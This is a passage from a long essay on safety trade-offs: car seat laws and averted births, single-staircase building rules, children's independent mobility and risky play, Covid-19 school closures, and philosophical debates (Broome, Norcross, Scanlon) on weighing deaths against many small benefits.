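A child car seat is far safer than no restraint, but researchers dispute whether it is any safer than a seat belt after the age of two. The economist Steven Levitt (2008) used federal records of all fatal American crashes and found that car seats and seat belts prevented deaths among children aged two to six about equally well.

Such records are a biased sample because they may leave out crashes in which a good seat saved a child and nobody died. Levitt therefore also did a separate analysis of two-car crashes in which someone in the other car had died, since the child's seat could not have affected whether those crashes were recorded.

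Jones and Ziebarth (2014), in *Successful Scientific Replication and Extension of Levitt (2008)*, rebuilt the analysis from the public data and got almost the same numbers. In the two-car crashes, about 7 per cent of unrestrained children died, and either a child seat or a seat belt reduced the risk by about 5 percentage points. The finding also held for 2004 to 2011.

They report that in the full sample, where 27 per cent of unrestrained children died, they could reliably detect only differences of 2.7 percentage points or more. A belted child's risk was about 14 per cent, so they could have missed a reduction of nearly a fifth from using seats. Elliott and colleagues (2006), whom Jones and Ziebarth mention as having reached a conflicting result, estimated that seats reduced deaths by 28 per cent when parents avoided serious mistakes in using them, and by 21 per cent with those mistakes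 included. The margin of error around the lower figure included zero. The two sets of results are therefore closer than the papers' titles suggest, and both are compatible with a modest benefit.

The evidence on injuries favours seats more clearly. Doyle and Levitt (2010) found no difference in serious injuries but 25 per cent fewer light ones among children aged two to six. Arbogast and colleagues (2009) found that children aged four to eight on boosters were 45 per cent less likely to be injured than those in belts alone. Anderson and colleagues (2017) found a 19 per cent reduction among children aged eight to twelve in Washington State. Parents who keep a ten-year-old on a booster probably also drive more carefully, and no study can fully adjust for that.

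The laws also prevent fewer deaths than the seats do, because some parents would use seats without a law and others ignore it. Nickerson and Solomon compared child death rates across states, years and ages, and their best estimate is that the laws prevented 57 deaths in 2017. Most of their estimates are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Between 1978 and 2017, deaths fell by 73 per cent among children up to eight and by 72 per cent among those aged nine to twelve, whom the laws mostly did not cover.

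Their most generous figure is 140, which treats every apparent reduction as real and every apparent increase as zero. This is not a true upper limit, because if the laws covered about 30 million children, the margin of error around the average effect would allow about 170. Eichelberger and colleagues (2012) studied five states that raised their age limits to seven or eight and found 17 per cent fewer fatal or incapacitating injuries among children of the affected ages, although the change in deaths alone was not significant.

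### The price at which the laws break even

Anyone who accepts these estimates still has to compare a few dozen deaths with several thousand births. Break-even analysis avoids having to price a birth in advance. The figures that follow are illustrative. Leaving out injuries and the cost of seats and cars, the central estimate gives a break-even value for each averted birth of

57 × $14.2 million ÷ 8,000 ≈ $101,000

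and 140 deaths would give about $250,000. If the laws averted only 5,200 births, the figures would be about $156,000 and $380,000. The laws are worth having only if an averted birth counts for less than this.

Counting prevented injuries could raise the threshold considerably. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $667,000 for a moderate injury, every 1,000 that the laws prevent in a year add about $83,000 per averted birth. Spending on larger cars could lower the threshold just as much. If 81,000 families a year each spent $10,000 more on a car because of the laws, the expense would cancel the value of preventing the 57 deaths. Roughly 17 million American households have two or three children. If 8 per cent of them own a larger car because of the laws and replace it every ten years, that is about 136,000 purchases a year. On those assumptions, the extra spending exceeds the value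 of preventing the deaths, even without counting averted births. However, buyers also get some enjoyment from a larger car, and many buy used.

Each increase in the age limit can be judged separately. Nickerson and Solomon's simulations suggest that a national limit of eight instead of seven would have averted about 157,000 more births over 38 years, or about 4,100 a year. Their estimate for seven-year-olds implies about six fewer deaths a year, but that estimate is indistinguishable from zero. The break-even value for that extra year is only about $22,000 per averted birth. Raising the limit from two to four averts few births, because few women have three children that close together.

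### What is an averted birth worth?

Standard cost-benefit analysis values outcomes by what people would pay for them. A child who is never conceived can't pay, so the analysis counts only the parents' loss, which comes out surprisingly small. If a couple would have a third child but for the $15,000 price of a minivan, and they decide not to buy one, a third child was worth less than $15,000 to them beyond the other costs of raising it. For 8,000 couples, the loss is at most $120 million, far less than the $809 million value of preventing 57 deaths.

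This reasoning assumes that the couple had the money, or could borrow it, and knew of every alternative, including the $50 seats. It also assumes that they could judge in advance how much they would value a child. People learn how much they value a child by having one, so the couple may have lost far more than their choice suggests. Nickerson and Solomon argue that, to justify the laws, a death must count for 57 to 141 times as much as an averted birth. People do demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to acquire it, but the ratios in the survey that Nickerson and Solomon cite run only from 1.4 to 16.5. VerBruggen finds this comparison distasteful, and it does seem to miss the point, because a child's death is also a disaster for the child.

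Many philosophers would also leave out a child who is never conceived, for moral reasons. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that "we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On this view, moral reasons come from what happens to people. A child who dies in a crash loses the rest of their life, but when a couple stops at two children, no third child exists to lose anything.

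The philosopher John Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality. He finds it attractive, but argues in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that it can't be right as it stands. Suppose a couple could have no third child, a third child with a tolerable life, or the same child with an excellent life. If adding a person is neutral, having the child is exactly as good as not having the child, whether the life would be tolerable or excellent. The two outcomes with the child must then be equally good, but the one with the excellent life is better for the child and worse for nobody.

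A defender of neutrality can reply that a world with the child is neither better nor worse than a world without, nor equal to it, like the family's two summers in Raz's test for incommensurable goods. Broome objects that this kind of neutrality can offset real harms. Suppose a government repeals the car seat laws, so that 57 more children die and 8,000 more are born. The deaths alone make things worse. But if the births leave the two worlds so loosely comparable that a small change on either side doesn't settle the ranking, repeal may no longer be worse overall than keeping the laws. The births would then have offset 57 deaths, even though they were supposed to count for nothing. Broome gives up the intuition and concludes that adding a person makes the world better if the person's life is good enough.

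Narveson's side can refuse to rank whole worlds and ask only who would have a complaint. That group would include the parents of the 57 children but not the children who were never born, who could not have complaints. Derek Parfit's non-identity problem challenges this answer. Suppose a woman is ill, and a child she conceives now will have a worse life than the different child she would have if she waited three months. Most people think she should wait, even though the child born now has no complaint, because he would never have existed if she had waited.

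Counting an averted birth as a full life is no easier to accept, because it implies that a couple who stopped at two children for the sake of their careers did something as bad as letting a child die. Even VerBruggen, who would like looser laws, says he would much rather decide against another child than see one of his own die. A death also brings grief and ends relationships, which are good reasons to weight it far more heavily than an averted birth.

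But even a very small weight on a birth can determine whether the laws have a net benefit. The table shows their net benefit in 2017 under several weights, again leaving out injuries, seats and cars.

| How an averted birth counts | Loss from 8,000 births ($ million) | Net benefit if 57 deaths prevented ($ million) | Net benefit if 140 deaths prevented ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | +809 | +1,988 |
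| As a $15,000 loss to the parents | 120 | +689 | +1,868 |
| As a hundredth of a death | 1,136 | −327 | +852 |
| As much as a death | 113,600 | −112,791 | −111,612 |

Someone who gives an averted birth even a fiftieth of the weight of a death has to reject the laws on either estimate, unless the injuries the laws prevent make up the difference, while a follower of Narveson can support them if the extra spending on cars is small. The disagreement is narrower over setting the age limit at eight instead of seven. Valuing an averted birth at a hundredth of a death puts it at $142,000, more than six times the break-even value for that extra year.

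### Two staircases

Car seat laws directly affect a couple's decision about having children, but building rules may also affect family size, by determining which homes get built. For decades, most American building codes have required a second staircase in apartment buildings of more than three storeys, so that residents can escape if fire or smoke blocks the first. New York City and Seattle allow one staircase in small buildings of up to six storeys.

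The second staircase affects the size of flats as well as the cost. Residents must be able to reach both staircases, so architects usually run a corridor down the middle of the building with flats on either side, and most of those flats have windows on one side only. Bedrooms need windows, so a three-bedroom flat takes up a long stretch of outside wall, and developers tend to build studios and one-bedroom flats instead. With a single staircase, a flat can run from the front of the building to the back, which makes it much easier to fit in several bedrooms, even on a narrow plot.

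*Small Single-Stairway Apartment Buildings Have Strong Safety Record* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2025) examined fire deaths from 2012 to 2024. The death rate in New York's 4,440 modern single-staircase buildings was the same as in the city's other housing. Pew found no death in New York or Seattle that it could attribute to the lack of a second staircase.

When an event fails to happen in *n* trials, a rough upper limit for its true rate is 3/*n*. The New York buildings had no deaths from the lack of a second staircase in about 58,000 building-years, if all of them stood throughout, so the missing staircase probably causes fewer than one death in 19,000 building-years. At $14.2 million per death prevented, a second staircase is worth at most about $740 a year to each building. With future benefits discounted at 7 per cent, it would be worth building only if it cost less than about $10,500, and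 a staircase and corridor cost many times that. If one fire had killed ten people for want of another way out, the figure would still be only about $35,000.

Firefighters object that a second staircase lets them climb while residents come down, and that averages are a poor guide to rare catastrophes. The 2017 fire in London's Grenfell Tower, which had one staircase, killed 72 people, and England now requires two staircases in new blocks of flats above 18 metres. But Grenfell had 24 storeys and flammable cladding. The evidence from New York supports single staircases only in small, modern buildings of up to six storeys, with an effective fire service nearby.

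The staircase rule's effect on births is much less certain than its effect on floor plans. Nickerson and Solomon cite a study by Isaac Hacamo (2020), which found that easier access to mortgages led to more births by helping people get housing. A shortage of family-sized flats therefore probably averts some births, but nobody seems to have measured how many. Even if averted births count for nothing, the rule costs more than it is worth in small buildings.

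## Childhood experience: play, independence and the count of child deaths

The third child that a couple decide not to have is hypothetical. Children who are already alive can lose something more concrete when adults try to keep them safe, such as the freedom to walk to a friend's house or spend an afternoon out of their parents' sight. Someone who counts only deaths will not notice this loss and may even mistake it for progress.

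### Safer streets or emptier ones

In 1971 researchers asked 629 children aged 7 to 11, in five parts of England ranging from inner London to rural Oxfordshire, how they got about and what their parents let them do alone. Hillman, Adams and Whitelegg went back to the same schools in 1990 for *One False Move*. They added children aged 11 to 15 and ran a parallel survey in five matching areas of West Germany. They treated each permission, such as crossing a main road or taking a bus alone, as a "licence" that parents grant when they think a child is ready.

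In 1971, 80 per cent of seven- and eight-year-olds went to school without an adult, but by 1990 only 9 per cent did. Over the same period traffic in Britain nearly doubled, and the number of children killed on the roads nearly halved. Hillman and colleagues attributed the fall in deaths to parents keeping their children in or driving them, rather than to safer roads. *Children's Freedom and Safety* (Hillman and Adams, 1992) goes back to 1923, when twice as many children a year died on British roads as in 1990, with less than a twenty-fifth of the traffic. Few people would infer from these figures that a child was safer playing in the road in 1990.

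Child road deaths roughly halved between 1971 and 1990, so if the time children spent near traffic on their own also halved, the danger to a child out alone stayed the same. Primary school children made at least twice as many unaccompanied weekend trips in 1971 as in 1990, which suggests that the danger did not fall. The share of 7- to 11-year-olds whose parents let them come home from school alone fell from 86 to 35 per cent, which would imply that the danger rose by about a quarter. The figures for seven- and eight-year-olds would imply that it more than quadrupled. These calculations are crude, because some of the children who died were in cars or with a parent, and because doctors in 1990 could save some who would have died in 1971. They can't show that the streets became more dangerous, but they do show that the fall in deaths is not evidence that the streets became safer.

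Shaw, Watson and colleagues (2013), in *Children's independent mobility*, repeated the survey in 2010.

| Children aged 7–11 with permission to do this alone (%) | England 1971 | England 1990 | England 2010 | Germany 1990 | Germany 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Come home from school | 86 | 35 | 25 | 91 | 76 |
| Cross main roads (children's answers) | 72 | 51 | 55 | 75 | 61 |
| Use local buses (children's answers) | 48 | 15 | 12 | 31 | 31 |

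Most of the decline in English children's freedom had happened by 1990, and secondary school pupils' freedom changed little after that. German families owned more cars than English ones in 1990 and still gave their children far more freedom, so the number of cars can't be the whole explanation. English parents in 2010 gave fear of traffic as their main reason for collecting children from school, but some also said they liked the time together or the exercise. The schools were not a random sample, and in 2010 only 36 per cent of the English secondary school parents replied. In a larger survey of over 18,000 children in 16 countries, researchers also found parents in England more restrictive than those in other European countries, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Worried parents are restricting children's freedom*.

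### What children gain from risky play

Most researchers in the field think that children lose something by staying indoors. If they are right, the fall in deaths is not pure gain, whatever caused it. Much of their evidence concerns *risky play*, meaning thrilling play with some chance of injury, such as climbing high, play fighting or exploring without an adult.

Brussoni, Gibbons and colleagues (2015), in *What is the Relationship between Risky Outdoor Play and Health in Children?*, found 18 studies that compared more risky play with less. They judged the overall effect on health to be positive and recommended that adults support such play, but they graded most of the evidence as very low quality. The best evidence came from a randomised trial with 221 Australian children, in which some schools put loose materials in the playground for 13 weeks and held a session for parents and teachers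 on how to think about risk. Children at these schools spent about 1.8 minutes a day more in energetic activity at break times than children at the other schools, but they were no more active over the whole day.

*Outdoor risky play and health-related outcomes in children aged 3–12 years* (Ramsden, Jerebine and colleagues, 2026), the newest review, covers 74 studies up to May 2026. Only five papers report randomised trials, and matching sample sizes suggest that they cover three separate trials. The trials tested playgrounds, not children's freedom to go out alone, and their results are mixed. In the largest, with 840 children, pupils at schools with redesigned playgrounds reported being happier at school after two years but not after one. The trial found no clear improvement in how the children got on with one another, and Ramsden and colleagues class its results for physical activity as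 negative.

The most consistent finding, reported by 13 of 14 studies, is that children with more independence are more active. Nearly all of these studies are correlational. Independence probably causes some of the extra activity, since walking to a friend's house is exercise, but energetic children may also press harder for permission to go out alone, and parents near a park may give it more readily. Interviews with parents, teachers and children give a much more favourable picture than the measurements do. Interviewees describe children becoming braver and learning to judge whether a branch will hold them, but many of the adults ran or had chosen the programmes they praised.

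Researchers know little about how risky play affects injuries. Ramsden and colleagues accepted only injury studies that state how many children faced the risk, and their review contains just one quantitative study of injuries. In that study, preschool children who tried more kinds of risky play had more injuries, although the difference was small among children with good self-control. Many people claim that small injuries in childhood teach children to avoid serious ones later, but nobody has tested the whole claim directly. In a non-randomised experiment with 76 young children, some took part in a programme of risky play and the rest served as a comparison group. Those in the programme got better at spotting risks on a computer but did not behave more skilfully on the playground.

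### Independence and mental health

Gray, Lancy and Bjorklund (2023) argue in *Decline in Independent Activity* that a major cause of worsening mental health among young Americans is that children have fewer chances to play and roam without adults in charge. Most discussion concentrates on the past 10 to 15 years, but they point out that the decline in mental health began decades ago, before smartphones existed. On their account, independent activity makes children happy at the time and teaches them that they can solve problems themselves, which protects them from anxiety later.

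The argument is made in a commentary that draws on several kinds of evidence, but mainly on two trends over the same decades. Ramsden and colleagues found only two quantitative studies of independence and mental health, neither of them randomised. In one, children whose parents let them cross roads alone were less happy, apparently because they missed having company. In the other, children who could go farther from home showed less distress, but formal permission to go places alone made no difference. In the closest thing to an experiment on independence itself, Ortiz and Fastman (2024) treated just four anxious children by having them do new things without their parents, and their anxiety fell.

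There are other explanations for the trend. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), agrees that children have lost too much free play but puts at least as much weight on smartphones and social media. Other researchers think that part of the apparent rise comes from doctors screening more teenagers and recording their problems differently. Pressure at school may matter too. Causation can also run the other way, since an anxious child may not want to go out. Anxious parents may not allow their children to go out, and children inherit some of their anxiety from their parents.

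The English surveys also raise a problem of timing. Most of the fall in independence came before 1990, and older children kept nearly all their permissions until 2010. If lost independence were the main cause of the sharp rise in teenagers' anxiety since about 2010, we would expect independence to have fallen more sharply shortly before then. Gray and colleagues can reply that the harm accumulates slowly, or that American children's freedom fell later. Their explanation is therefore more plausible for the slow decline in children's well-being since the 1960s than for the recent surge in anxiety.

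### Writing down the value of a hazard

Officials have to decide whether to approve playgrounds before better trials are available, and cost-benefit analysts have no reliable price for children's play. British play organisations developed a method called *benefit-risk assessment*, in which the assessor records what children gain from a feature alongside the harm it may do, then decides whether the risk is worth accepting. David Ball, Tim Gill and Bernard Spiegal explained how to do this in *Managing Risk in Play Provision* (2008). In 2012 the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, agreed that the goal is to weigh risks against benefits, not to eliminate risk. The international standard ISO 4980 (2023) applies the same method to sport and recreation generally.

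In 2024 the Canadian Paediatric Society advised doctors to talk to parents about the value of outdoor risky play, and to aim to keep children as safe as necessary rather than as safe as possible. The society distinguishes a risk, which a child can see and decide whether to take, from a hazard, which the child can't recognise or manage. For example, a high branch is a risk to a child who can see how high it is, but a rotten branch that looks sound is a hazard.

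Suppose a school has a climbing frame 2.5 metres high, which 150 children use on 190 days a year, and one child has broken an arm there in the past four years. An assessment of the frame might read as follows.

| Feature | What could happen | What children gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between two bars | A young child's head gets stuck | Nothing | Close the gap |
| Loose handhold | A sudden fall | Nothing | Fix it and check it monthly |
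| Thin, worn bark on the ground | Harder landings | Nothing | Top up the bark |
| Height of 2.5 metres | Bruises, and sometimes a broken arm | Strength, and the satisfaction of mastering a fear | Keep, with an easier route up for beginners |

The first three decisions are easy because gaps and loose handholds don't make play more enjoyable. Safety standards have done most of their good on hazards like these. Brussoni and colleagues report that head entrapment and strangulation, once the main causes of death on playgrounds, are now extremely rare. Replacing the bark with rubber would be a worse choice, since rubber costs more and they cite evidence that it leads to more fractures.

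Deciding whether to lower the frame is harder. Suppose that fresh bark would reduce broken arms from one every four years to one every six, and that lowering the frame to 1.5 metres as well would reduce them to one every twelve. Suppose also that fifty of the older children would then find it dull and stop using it, so that together they would lose 50 × 190 = 9,500 days of climbing a year. The lower frame would prevent a further twelfth of a broken arm each year. If we class a broken arm as a moderate injury, which the U.S. Department of Transportation values at $667,000, that reduction is worth about $55,600 a year. The lower frame is then the better choice only if a day's climbing is worth less than about $5.85 to a child.

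A British analyst using quality-adjusted life years would put the loss much lower. Six weeks at 0.7 of full health is a loss of 0.035 of a year, or about £2,400 at the Treasury's valuation, which reduces the break-even value of a day's climbing to about 2 pence. The American figure is an average for a class of injuries, some of which do lasting damage. The British calculation assumes that the arm heals perfectly, and it leaves out the hospital bill and the small chance of a much worse fall. The right value is presumably somewhere between the two, and most people who have watched a child reach the top of a climb would keep the high frame across much of that range. If the frame were lowered, the fifty older children might also climb a wall instead, in which case the change would save less than it seems.

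The method is weakest in its column of benefits. An assessor can write "builds confidence" beside almost anything, and the trials of risky play give little idea of how much confidence it builds or how long the effect lasts. Listing benefits still corrects a bias towards removing equipment, because a school that keeps a climbing frame may have to answer for a broken arm, but a school with a dull playground does not get sued for it. Ball, whose own cost-benefit analysis cast doubt on rubber surfacing, notes that serious playground injuries in Britain did not fall as standards became stricter, even though fewer children were using the playgrounds.

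### When the schools closed

School closures during the Covid-19 pandemic may have taken more from children at once than any other safety measure. All four nations of the United Kingdom closed schools to most children from 23 March 2020. Ministers in England began planning for closures only the day before they decided on them, according to evidence in BBC News' *One day of planning went into Covid school closures, inquiry hears*. Gavin Williamson, then the education secretary, said officials wrote the government's paper on closures overnight.

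Covid-19 posed little danger to children. Sweden kept schools open for pupils under 16 in spring 2020, and Ludvigsson and colleagues (2021) found that, of nearly 2 million children, 15 needed intensive care with Covid-19 by the end of June and none died. Governments closed schools mainly to stop children from carrying the virus to adults. Children had an interest in their parents and grandparents staying alive, but they bore most of the burden of a policy that mostly protected other people.

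Part of the harm is measurable. Engzell, Frey and Verhagen (2021) compared the test results of Dutch primary pupils before and after an eight-week school closure and found that they had learned little or nothing at home. The loss was up to 60 per cent larger for children whose parents had little education. Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell (2023) pooled 42 studies from 15 countries and estimated the average loss at about 35 per cent of a school year's learning.

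The other losses are harder to measure. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Life changed so quickly* (2025) introduces research based on interviews with 600 people aged 9 to 22 about the pandemic. At the opening of its hearings on children, the Inquiry heard that children struggled to make and keep friends, and that much of their lives moved online. One child described crying with happiness when a grandmother could finally visit and got into bed with the children. Some of these losses came from the ban on household visits rather than school closures, and a grandmother who caught the virus might have died.

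### How many deaths would justify it

If closing schools during the Covid-19 pandemic lowered the lifetime earnings of each of 10 million pupils by 1 per cent, and those earnings have a present value of £500,000 a pupil, the loss is £5,000 a pupil, or £50 billion in total. One per cent is fairly optimistic, because it assumes that pupils make up about two-thirds of the loss. If a year of school adds 8 per cent to earnings, losing 35 per cent of a year would lower them by 2.8 per cent without any catching up. If each person who died of Covid-19 lost 8 quality-adjusted life years, valued at £70,000 each, preventing a death was worth £560,000. The closures would then have had to prevent about 90,000 deaths to offset the lost earnings alone.

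In March 2020 researchers at Imperial College London predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything. The break-even figure is about 18 per cent of that total. Viner and colleagues (2020) reported that in models of the epidemic, school closures alone prevented only 2 to 4 per cent of deaths, or 10,000 to 20,000. On that estimate, the closures would prevent far fewer deaths than they needed to break even.

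But no government closed schools alone. An epidemic grows when its *reproduction number*, the average number of people each infected person infects, is above 1, and shrinks when it is below 1. Brauner and colleagues (2021) compared measures across 41 countries and estimated that closing schools and universities together reduced this number by 38 per cent, with a range from 16 to 54. Suppose that all the other measures had brought it down to 1.3. A 38 per cent cut would take it to 0.8, and the epidemic would die away, but a 16 per cent cut would take it only to 1.1, and the epidemic would continue to grow. The same closure could therefore prevent very many deaths or only postpone some of them.

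Studies that isolate the effect of school closures suggest it is smaller. In Sweden, pupils over 16 studied at home while younger ones went to school. Vlachos, Hertegård and Svaleryd (2021) found that teachers of the younger group tested positive about twice as often as teachers of the older group, but parents of the younger group tested positive only 17 per cent more often than parents of the older group. Fukumoto, McClean and Nakagawa (2021) compared similar Japanese towns with open and closed schools in the spring of 2020 and found no sign that closures reduced infections. But the virus was still rare in Japan, so closures had fewer infections to prevent.

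### "Infinite value"

Francis Collins, who directed the US National Institutes of Health until 2021, later bluntly described how people in public health had reasoned. "You attach infinite value to stopping the disease and saving a life," he said, and none to the disruption of people's lives, including those of children kept out of school. He was speaking in a public conversation with Wilk Wilkinson, a Minnesota trucking manager and sharp critic of the pandemic response. The conversation took place in July 2023 in Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, at a convention organised by Braver Angels, a group that brings political opponents together to talk. Franklin Matters' *Via Braver Angels* (2023) links to the group's video recordings of the convention. The remark attracted wide attention only around the New Year, when columnists quoted it, as in Townhall (2024).

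The remark is better treated as evidence of which costs people in Collins's position were used to discussing than as a confession, which is how people often cite it. It exactly describes minimising a single quantity, but Collins was criticising that way of thinking with hindsight, and his agency did not decide whether schools closed. No government acted as if a life had infinite value. They all kept food shops open, and they reopened schools while people were still dying.

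*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, argues that planners had warned before the pandemic that the evidence for measures such as school closures was weak and the harms would be large. It says governments then adopted these measures without weighing the harms, and treated people who raised them as irresponsible. The book also reports that American states with stricter rules had no fewer deaths before vaccines arrived. That comparison is suggestive, but it can't isolate the effect of school closures, because the virus reached states at different times and people in states with looser rules also stayed at home.

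In Britain the official findings support part of their criticism. According to the *Briefing* by the Children's Rights Alliance for England (CRAE), the Inquiry's November 2025 report concluded that ministers had failed to anticipate harm to children, made too few assessments of it, and caused avoidable harm. These findings concern how ministers decided, and leave open whether better-informed ministers would have closed the schools anyway.

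### The case for closing them

Closing schools looks easier to justify given what was known in March 2020. An epidemic that doubles every four days grows elevenfold in two weeks, so waiting for good evidence could have led to more deaths than any of the measures under discussion. Children are among the main spreaders of influenza, and nobody yet knew that the new virus was different. Closures could also be reversed after a month, unlike deaths. Many teachers were ill and many parents were already keeping their children at home, so the cancelled lessons would have been poor anyway.

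This is a good argument for closing schools quickly when the danger is unknown. It weakens each week as the evidence improves and the lost learning accumulates. Denmark reopened its primary schools in mid-April 2020. England's schools stayed closed to most pupils until June or later, and closed again in January 2021, when the evidence on children was much better.

For the second closure, defenders can instead argue that vaccination had begun, so delaying an infection by two months often meant that it never killed anybody. Hospitals were also close to full, and a new variant had raised the reproduction number. The second closure may therefore have been easier to justify than the later weeks of the first, although pupils had already lost months of school. Both closures should be compared with the other things a government could have closed. The virus also spread in shops and pubs, whose owners,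 unlike schoolchildren, could vote and receive compensation.

### Whose willingness to pay counts for a child

Children have no income, so economists usually value risks to them by asking their parents or observing what the parents do. This method is awkward even for valuing the risk of death. Someone who walks a child to a school ten minutes away and fetches the child in the afternoon spends 40 minutes a day walking, or about 127 hours in a school year. At $21.80 an hour, that time is worth about $2,800. At the official value of a statistical life, escorting would have to lower the child's yearly chance of dying by about 1 in 5,100 to be worth that much. That is more than three times the average Briton's yearly risk of dying on the roads in the early 2000s.

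Parents who do this may value their child's life far above $14.2 million, and many would say so. They may also enjoy the walk, or fear what the neighbours would think. An economist who observes only the walk can't separate these motives. When a parent keeps a child at home for the parent's own peace of mind, the child loses an afternoon out, so the amount the parent would pay for the restriction doesn't measure its effect on the child. The conflict can also run the other way, as when a busy parent describes simply leaving a child alone as giving the child independence.

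Parents, like everyone else, are better at judging a bruise than an effect on the adult their child will become. Surveys of life satisfaction could in principle measure the loss in wellbeing-years, but any effect of one walk or one climbing frame is too small to detect. Adults who roamed freely as children often say they would not have missed it, but their accounts leave out the children who were killed by cars.

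The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that parents hold some rights in trust for the adult a child will become, which he called the child's right to an open future. The idea is useful because it changes the question from what the parents would pay to what the grown child could reasonably complain of. On this view, death has great weight because it closes every future, but a childhood so protected that the adult is afraid to travel alone also has some weight. The idea doesn't provide a way to decide how many such childhoods would balance one death.

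Children can answer some of the questions themselves, and researchers for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked them directly, though only afterwards. Welsh ministers have had a legal duty since 2011 to consider children's rights in every decision. The Inquiry heard that officials are expected, under the Welsh Government's own scheme, to formally assess the effects on children, including unintended effects. Such an assessment can at least bring friendship and play to ministers' attention when they have only a night to decide.

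Even when analysts count the loss, they give it less weight because it comes later. If a decision made when a child is eight costs that person $1,000 at the age of thirty, the loss counts as $226 at a discount rate of 7 per cent a year and $511 at 3.1 per cent. The deaths that the decision prevents would have come at once, so they count in full. The Inquiry expects to publish its report on children in 2027, when the youngest pupils sent home in March 2020 will be eleven or twelve. Economists will have to wait another two decades to see what those pupils earn.

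## Would a right not to be put at risk forbid ordinary life?

When governments closed schools, children gave something up so that other people would be safer. Drivers usually do the opposite and gain something by making other people less safe. A parent who drives a child to school saves a few minutes and slightly raises the chance that somebody else's child will die. Many people would say that nobody has a right to endanger another person to save a few minutes. Applied strictly, that principle would forbid the parent to drive at all, and by the same reasoning nobody would be allowed to fly over houses or put up a tall building beside a pavement.

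This is the logical form of the slippery-slope argument, applied to a moral principle. One response is to drop the principle and accept that small benefits to many people can outweigh somebody's death. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, usually accept this, and the philosopher Alastair Norcross argues that nearly everyone else already does.

### Norcross's speed limit

Critics of consequentialism object that if harms simply add up, some number of mild headaches must be worse than one death, and it would be right to kill an innocent person to relieve them. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, accepts this implication and argues that his critics are in no position to object.

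1. A national speed limit of 50 mph in the United States would save many lives a year.
2. What people would lose by it is convenience.
3. Nobody has a moral duty to impose it.
4. So it can be permissible to let some people die for the sake of small benefits to many others.
5. No important moral difference separates this from letting one person die, or even killing one, to relieve enough headaches.
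6. So some number of headaches outweighs a death.

A few readers reject the third premise and call for the 50 mph limit. Norcross replies that the same argument then supports a limit of 40 mph, then 30, and then abolishing private cars, and he thinks very few people would accept all of those conclusions.

He also has an argument that doesn't depend on roads. A sprained ankle is worse than a mild headache, but billions of headaches are worse than one sprain. Enough sprains are likewise worse than a broken ankle, and so on through worse injuries until enough mutilations are worse than a death. If "worse than" is transitive, meaning that A is worse than C whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then enough headaches are worse than a death. Anyone who rejects the last step must hold that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everybody in the universe. Some philosophers deny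 that "worse than" is transitive, which seems hard to accept.

### Is the speed limit really such a trade?

Most resistance to the speed-limit argument concerns the fifth premise. Norcross considers eight possible differences between the road deaths and the death that relieves the headaches, and rejects them all. One is that nobody can name the people who die because of a higher limit. Norcross replies that a governor who bombs a ruined city without knowing who has survived does no less wrong than one who has the survivors killed by name. Another is that voters choose the government that sets the limit, but he points out that children can't vote. A third is that drivers accept the danger, to which he replies that some victims never go near a road and die from breathing exhaust.

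Other critics say a government that sets a high speed limit only lets people die and doesn't intend their deaths. Norcross answers with the example of Fred, who is hurrying to catch a train with the only cure for an outbreak of headaches when he passes a drowning baby. If Fred keeps going, he doesn't kill the baby or intend its death, yet most people would condemn him however many headaches he relieved.

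The example is effective, but Norcross's list leaves out one way it differs from the speed limit. The baby is almost certain to die, while each road user runs a slight extra risk and usually gets something in return. On this reply, each person trades a little of their own safety for their own time, so the higher limit doesn't trade some people's lives for other people's convenience.

Suppose a lower speed limit would prevent 3,000 deaths a year among 300 million people and add ten hours to each person's yearly travel. Each person's risk of death would fall by 1 in 100,000, which is worth $142 at the official value of a statistical life (VSL). The time each person lost would be worth $218 at the official $21.80 an hour. People thinking only of themselves could therefore prefer the higher limit, and justifying it doesn't require adding one person's minutes to another's. If the lower limit added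 only five hours, the same people should prefer the lower limit. This version of the argument has a stopping point, because at some speed the extra safety is no longer worth each person's own time.

The reply does not cover a child on the pavement or anyone else who bears the danger and gets little from fast traffic. Norcross has also used people's willingness to take small risks to support his own view. In *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), he supposes that five million people would each rather run a one-in-a-million risk of death than have a headache for a day. About five of them would die, so he concludes that one certain death would be better than the five million risks, and therefore better than five million headaches. The weak step is the claim that one certain death is better than the five million risks. It looks obvious to someone who adds up deaths, but someone who asks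 what each person could object to will see one person losing their life and five million people each bearing a tiny risk.

### Scanlon's test and thirty deaths

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed that way of thinking in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). His theory, *contractualism*, permits only actions allowed by principles that no individual could reasonably reject. The theory considers each person's objections separately, so many small objections can't combine into a large one. A person also can't reasonably reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

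Scanlon describes Jones, a worker trapped in a television transmitter room and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. On Scanlon's view, the rescuers must switch off the transmitter however many millions are watching, because no single viewer has an objection anywhere near as strong as Jones's. By the same reasoning, it would be wrong to sacrifice a life to relieve headaches.

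It is much less clear how to apply the test to risks. Suppose an activity gives each of 300 million people a 1-in-10-million chance of dying in a year. The expected number of deaths is 30, and the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 10 trillion. A contractualist can judge the activity *ex post*, by what will actually happen to people. On this view, each person who will die has an overwhelming objection, so even one death is enough to forbid the activity unless the people who want it would suffer something comparable without it.

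The alternative is to judge the activity *ex ante*, by each person's chances beforehand. Each person then objects only to a 1-in-10-million risk, worth $1.42 at the official VSL. Anyone who would lose more than that from a ban has the stronger objection, and the activity may go ahead. Across 300 million people, $1.42 each adds up to $426 million, the same total as 30 expected deaths at $14.2 million each. So when everyone bears the same risk and gets the same benefit, the ex ante test gives the same answer as cost-benefit analysis.

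### Fried's charge

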